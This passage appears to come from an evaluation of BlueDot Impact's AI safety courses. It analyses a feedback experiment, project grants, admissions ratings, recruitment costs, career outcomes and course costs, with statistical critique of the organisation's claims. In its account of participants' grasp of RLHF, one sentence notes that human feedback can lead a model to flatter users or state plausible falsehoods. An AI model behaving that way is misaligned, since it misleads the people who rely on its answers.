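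Staff wrote comments throughout each proposal and added general advice on narrowing the project or making it more novel or useful. Participants in both groups still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator, so the test measured only what the central team's comments added. Judges scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and research quality counted double in the total.

| | Feedback from staff (41) | No feedback from staff (40) |
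|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Average score for communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average score for relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Average score for research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Average total score, out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. BlueDot concluded that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. It suggested that participants might already have had enough advice from their groups, or that early criticism might have discouraged them. It also suggested that staff might have commented mostly on ideas, when beginners' projects depend more on having the time and skill to carry them out. BlueDot had not tested any of these explanations.

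The test was too small to show that feedback doesn't help. The submission rates correspond to 32 of 41 projects with feedback and 34 of 40 without, a difference of about −7 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 41 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 40), or about 8.6 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −24 to +10 points, so feedback could have discouraged many participants or produced an extra project from every ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the submission rate from 80% to 90%, BlueDot would have needed about 200 proposals in each group.

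BlueDot described its figures for high-quality projects as percentages of the projects submitted, but no whole number out of 32 rounds to 49%, and none out of 34 rounds to 60%. The figures do match 20 out of 41 and 24 out of 40, so BlueDot seems to have divided by the number of proposals, including those that never became finished projects. If so, the judges gave the top rating to about 63% of the submitted projects with feedback and 71% of those without. Across all proposals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −33 to +10 points, so a modest benefit from feedback remains possible here too.

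The average scores are harder to interpret because judges could score only finished projects. If feedback affected who finished, the two groups of finished projects may not have been comparable. Only the communication score was higher with feedback, which is odd because staff had mostly given advice on the ideas.

BlueDot was still right to question whether the comments were worthwhile, because they took a lot of staff time and the test showed no sign of a large benefit. Some participants told interviewers that they didn't know whether their ideas were any good because nobody had commented on them. A quick reply saying that an idea was suitable might have reassured them with much less work from staff, but BlueDot did not test that.

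### Small grants for projects

BlueDot started giving participants small grants in April 2024, after several had asked for help with costs. The grants, described in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, could cover expenses such as computing power, software and access to research papers, but not participants' time or laptops. Participants had to agree the spending in advance and then claim it back, which reduced the risk that anyone would take the money and do nothing.

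Jones described the scheme as offering £50 to £2,000. The median request in the March alignment round was £267, and the median award was £200. BlueDot approved 93% of applications and took an average of 7.2 hours to decide. It expected to spend about £2,250 in total, including staff time.

Two of the prize-winning projects had grants. Most applicants said that without the money they would have dropped their project or done a much more limited version. They had a reason to say so, since the scheme was for people who could not otherwise afford the work. Even so, the scheme cost little enough that one or two good projects could have justified it. It also helped at least one participant who never applied. This person had expected to spend thousands of pounds on running AI models, but the availability of grants prompted them to work out the cost, which came to about £10.

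The scheme has since grown beyond course projects. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact reported making 77 rapid grants worth more than $50,000 over the previous few months, mostly to participants and facilitators doing technical research. It also raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and began openly inviting applications for other work, such as running local events. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, the limit is now $20,000, and grants can cover living costs and the recipient's own time.

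### The standalone project course

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes the separate project course as 25 hours of work, down from 30 earlier in 2026. About eight participants meet for an hour each week to discuss their progress with an AI safety expert. Graduates of the Technical AI Safety course get priority but still have to apply. Participants should already be comfortable with coding, because the expert helps them choose and refine a project but does not teach programming. Those who can't code may do a written project instead.

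BlueDot encourages participants to extend an existing paper or improve research code, and then publish their work. Participants in the January 2026 round had five weeks to do this. One of them, Ivan Wiryadi, took a published method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity and tested it on Indonesian translations, where it worked almost as well as in the original language. Because the method and tests already existed, the project had a clear starting point and a limited scope, which many participants in 2024 had struggled to find for themselves.

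BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once there are promising results. Participants with the best projects can give two- or three-minute talks at an online event and then answer questions in small groups.

The separate project course addresses several complaints from 2024. Everyone has chosen to do a project, and each group has an expert who can help with technical problems. But the time allowed is only slightly longer, and participants join a new group after the taught course, as they did in March 2024. This may matter less when they have applied for the project course and know what to expect. A high completion rate would not show that the course works better than the old project phase, because the people most likely to drop out may never apply.

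## Choosing participants and measuring results

In the March 2024 alignment round, BlueDot based most of its admissions decisions on applicants' answers to three open questions. Staff scored each application on several criteria, then combined the scores with their own judgement into an overall rating of "strong no", "weak no", "neutral", "weak yes" or "strong yes". After a second look, they usually accepted applicants with either "yes" rating and some rated "neutral".

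### How well the ratings predicted anything

After the round, Jones compared the "strong yes" participants with everyone else on the course:

| | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in recommendations was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. If ratings and recommendations were unrelated, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. But Jones made three comparisons, and three independent tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck. Facilitators also varied a lot in how readily they recommended people.

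Jones suspected that two effects had cancelled each other out. The top-rated participants were often keener to learn and to enter the field, but they were also busier.

The comparison also covers only people BlueDot accepted, so the ratings may still be useful for turning away people who have misunderstood the course, even if they do little to separate good applicants from very good ones. But Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. Their applications showed strong skills, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now working in AI safety or seriously trying to.

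For some of the analysis, Jones used a broader category, the "strong participant". People qualified if they submitted a high-quality project, if their facilitator singled them out, or if they had a "strong yes" application. The category is partly circular, because every "strong yes" applicant qualified automatically. Neutral applicants made up 25% of the course, and their share of strong participants would have been lower than that even if the ratings predicted nothing. The actual share was 20%, which Jones took as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power.

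The category also left out people BlueDot thought promising. One participant worked in national security and could not share their project. Others fell ill or prioritized their senior government jobs.

Jones thought the neutral applicants who did well had mostly been vague about how they would use the course to do good. BlueDot made the questions clearer and matched them more closely to the scoring criteria. Jones reported that BlueDot also let applicants write up to seven sentences per answer instead of four, and stopped asking which university they attended because the answer predicted little. The new form seemed slightly more accurate, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

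BlueDot had also debated whether to admit every good applicant or to admit only applicants it was confident were good. Wrongly rejecting someone is a more serious mistake under the first policy. Until 2024 the question hardly arose, because a shortage of facilitators limited the number of places. Once BlueDot had teaching fellows, the weak predictions became an argument for accepting more borderline applicants.

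### Career stage, country and writing

PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project, at 27%. Jones thought this might be because they had flexible schedules and were used to similar work. He was surprised that postdocs and professors did worst, at 6%. He did not give the size of either group, so the 6% could be a single person.

Attendance differed by career stage too:

| | Average sessions attended | Average absences |
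|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| School pupils | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Professionals may find it easier to attend because they work regular hours, while students' timetables change. Professionals who take an online course may also be unusually serious about it. BlueDot had seen similar problems with undergraduates on its pandemics course, which makes the pattern more believable than the project figures. It had also admitted a few school pupils after trying to select for commitment, but most still attended poorly.

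For the June round, Jones planned to prioritise PhD students, keep favouring professionals over undergraduates, and ask school pupils for stronger evidence that they would attend.

Jones decided not to select participants by country, although 94% of strong participants came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. People in richer countries might have had a better education, more time and money for a project, or a more reliable internet connection. Fluency in English could also matter, since judges scored projects partly on communication. Jones thought that filtering by country would be unfair and could increase inequality, especially when BlueDot might be able to address some of these causes directly. It had already offered small grants for projects and for better microphones.

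Jones planned to consider writing quality in borderline cases. All the strong participants' applications that BlueDot reviewed were clear and answered the questions directly. He acknowledged that this evidence was partly circular, because clear writing helped people earn a high project rating. He suggested having language models score the writing in old applications, then comparing the scores with some result other than project quality.

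### Where participants came from

In March, about 51% of applicants, and 60% of those BlueDot accepted, had heard about the course through a recommendation. A third of the accepted applicants who heard about it this way were from the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Another quarter came through 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice.

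BlueDot accepted 58% of applicants from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI safety is a common subject. It did not consider the source of an application when deciding whom to accept. Jones thought these applicants were more likely to share BlueDot's view of AI safety and to have considered what they could contribute. They also did well on the course, with 16% of participants from 80,000 Hours and 30% of those from LessWrong submitting high-quality projects.

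BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants who came from the YouTube channel Rational Animations, but 45% of those it accepted missed at most one session, the highest share from any source.

LinkedIn advertisements were the worst source of applicants. BlueDot accepted 14% of the people who applied through them, and a third of those accepted dropped out, about twice the average. None submitted a high-quality project or earned a facilitator's recommendation, though there were too few of them to draw firm conclusions.

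For June, BlueDot used new advertisements, aimed mostly at technical professionals, and tried more platforms. BlueDot Impact chose not to advertise to university students. They were much cheaper to reach, but in its experience undergraduates attended less, produced weaker projects and were less likely to enter the field. Jones reported these costs:

| Platform | Per click | Per application | Per accepted applicant |
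|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | – |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | – |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | – | – |

The cost of a click was a poor guide to the cost of finding a participant. Clicks from Reddit cost about a tenth as much as clicks from LinkedIn, but applications from Reddit cost about 20 times as much.

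The figures are less precise than they look because BlueDot often had to decide how much credit an advertisement deserved. For example, if someone clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement but had first heard of the course from a friend, BlueDot credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. BlueDot also wrote that it accepted a higher proportion of applicants from LinkedIn than from other sources, but the costs in the table imply acceptance rates of 33% for LinkedIn and 40% for Twitter.

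BlueDot had no completion figures when it published its analysis of the platforms. If LinkedIn recruits did as well as the average June participant, 28% of them submitted a high-quality project, and BlueDot spent at least £810 on advertising for each of those projects. If they did as badly as LinkedIn recruits had in March, none of them submitted one.

Some people already working in AI safety told BlueDot they had seen its advertisements on Twitter and Reddit. BlueDot took this as a sign that it was reaching suitable people, but noted that it could equally mean the advertisements were reaching the wrong people, because the course is meant to bring in people not yet in the field. Recommendations have the same problem, since LessWrong readers may do good projects because they were already heading for a career in AI safety, in which case the course adds less.

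### What BlueDot measured in place of impact

BlueDot runs its courses so that more people with the right motivation, skills and knowledge will do useful work on important problems. Jones explained that this is hard to measure directly because BlueDot would have to know whether graduates were doing good and how much the course had contributed. It would also have to wait, because many people need further training before they can achieve much.

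BlueDot therefore relied on what it could observe during the course. It assumed that, other things being equal, more accepted applicants, higher resource ratings, better attendance, a better grasp of the material, and more and better projects were signs of progress. These are reasonable measures of how well a course runs, but they can mislead about its effects. For example, a civil servant who skips the project but uses the material at work lowers the course's measured results, and a student who writes an excellent project raises them even if the student then takes an unrelated job.

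After the June round, staff also made their own assessment, based on interviews, projects and conversations with facilitators. Jones judged that BlueDot was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation and skills. Participants had got better at telling good research ideas from bad ones, but most had only gone from poor to okay. He wondered whether an alignment course was the right place to teach general skills such as critical thinking and writing, although employers said that many applicants lacked them. BlueDot considered admitting only people who already had these skills, but relatively few people did.

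Jones was happier with what participants had learned, and said they picked up knowledge "very well". Part of the evidence came from a small test. BlueDot Impact asked people it interviewed from the June round to explain RLHF, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. A full answer would have covered these steps:

1. People compare several answers to the same prompt.
2. After many comparisons, each answer gets a score, much as chess players get a rating from their wins and losses.
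3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these scores.
4. Developers train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing it too much.

Most people gave an accurate but vague account. They remembered that human feedback pushes a model towards answers people like, and that this can lead it to flatter users or say things that sound right but aren't. Few could explain how the feedback changes the model. This level of understanding is probably enough for a policy analyst, but someone hoping to do research on RLHF would need to know more. "Very well" seems too generous a description, given that the topic took up most of a session.

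BlueDot interviewed no dropouts, so the people it spoke to were also likely to be among the better students. It did not say how many people it interviewed, or how many could have explained RLHF before the course.

Most interviewees said they had achieved what they wanted, and several called the course the best they had ever taken. A BlueDot staff member conducted the interviews, so some of this may have been politeness. The answers about RLHF are better evidence, because describing a reward model requires some understanding of it. Some people had misunderstood what the course was about and stayed because they found it interesting, which helps attendance but may do little for AI safety.

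### The follow-up of the 2022 course

BlueDot's best evidence about careers comes from an earlier course. In May 2024 it published a follow-up of the 2022 alignment round, which had received 450 applications and led to 342 offers. From the applications, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 people were working on AI safety when it accepted them. In 2024 it checked the 342 people's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and sent them a survey. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety. BlueDot gave this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

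Of the 105 people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety, so the figure does not mean that the course brought another 105 people into the field. BlueDot credited the course with helping these 85 find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career because they had other plans or none. BlueDot compared these plans with what the 20 did next and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have been working on AI safety without the course. At the end of its article, however, BlueDot made this claim about all 20.

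The estimate could be too high. Someone without career plans in early 2022 had many other reasons to consider AI safety over the next two years, including the release of ChatGPT. People who enjoyed a course may also give it too much credit for what they did afterwards, and BlueDot had an interest in a good result. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the 85 might have given up on AI safety without the course, and an online search could have missed people whose work was not public.

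Bernardi (2024) went too far in arguing, in *How educational courses help build fields*, that because people take a course when they are already interested in its subject, organisers can never know what participants would otherwise have done. BlueDot could have got some evidence by using the same methods to look up the 108 applicants who received no offer. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect. But if many of them had also entered the field, BlueDot would have had good reason to lower its estimate.

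The follow-up can't measure the effect of the 2024 redesign because its participants took the course in 2022. At that time, the curriculum was a static list of readings, and the discussion plans were a few open-ended questions. BlueDot expected its newer courses to have a greater effect because they were better taught and the field offered more jobs. That is plausible, but more job openings would also have made it easier to enter the field without a course.

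### What the courses cost

The 2022 course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. If all 20 career changes were due to the course, each cost about £7,500. If only half were, each cost about £15,000. Neither estimate includes any benefit to the other 85.

BlueDot put the cost of the 2024 governance course at roughly £600 per participant. Its *Case for Support* forecast that the average across its courses would fall from £1,200 per student in 2023 to £550 in 2024. The 2023 figure was probably high because BlueDot was building software and curricula for relatively few students. These figures may not all include the same expenses, so they are a weak basis for judging whether the courses had become more efficient since 2022.

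BlueDot also considered charging for the courses, partly to test whether participants valued them. Jones found that people who had taken a course would have paid much more than applicants would. Some applicants would have been suspicious of a course costing less than $500, while others would not have paid more than $85. Several very promising applicants, especially civil servants and students, said any fee would be a problem, so BlueDot kept payment optional.

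### Later figures and outside evaluations

BlueDot does not appear to have published a similar follow-up of the 2024 rounds, although about as much time has passed since them as had passed when it followed up the 2022 course. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022 and that around 1,000 of them "now work in high-impact jobs". That count may include people who already had such jobs when they applied, as 18 of the 123 people in the 2022 follow-up did.

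By November 2026, BlueDot Impact reported having trained over 10,000 people, including 3,500 in 2024. In July it still reported "over 5,000", which was probably out of date. It now also states that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, criticised the 25% figure because BlueDot had not defined "impactful role", said how many graduates it had counted, or explained its method. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, examined 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

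She suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference in how many work in AI safety would probably be due to the programme. Much of this career information is on public profiles, but organisers would need consent or another legal basis to use old application scores in this way. She warned that many programmes are too small to do this alone. BlueDot has far more applicants than most, and in March 2024 it accepted some neutral applicants and turned others away. If it had chosen among them by lottery, it would have had a fair comparison with almost no extra effort.

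Such a study would mainly measure the effect on borderline applicants. A commenter who works with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that it would miss most of the benefit, because the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When a different commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. She also raised a problem that the comparison would not solve: a graduate who gets a job adds little if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken it.

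BlueDot's funders may know more about its results than they have published. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a grant of about $25.6 million to BlueDot over three years. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists an earlier grant, from August 2024, of about $2.5 million after a revision. Neither announcement assesses BlueDot's results. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended both grants. In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of his programme without publishing them. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees, but gave no evidence that it had evaluated BlueDot.
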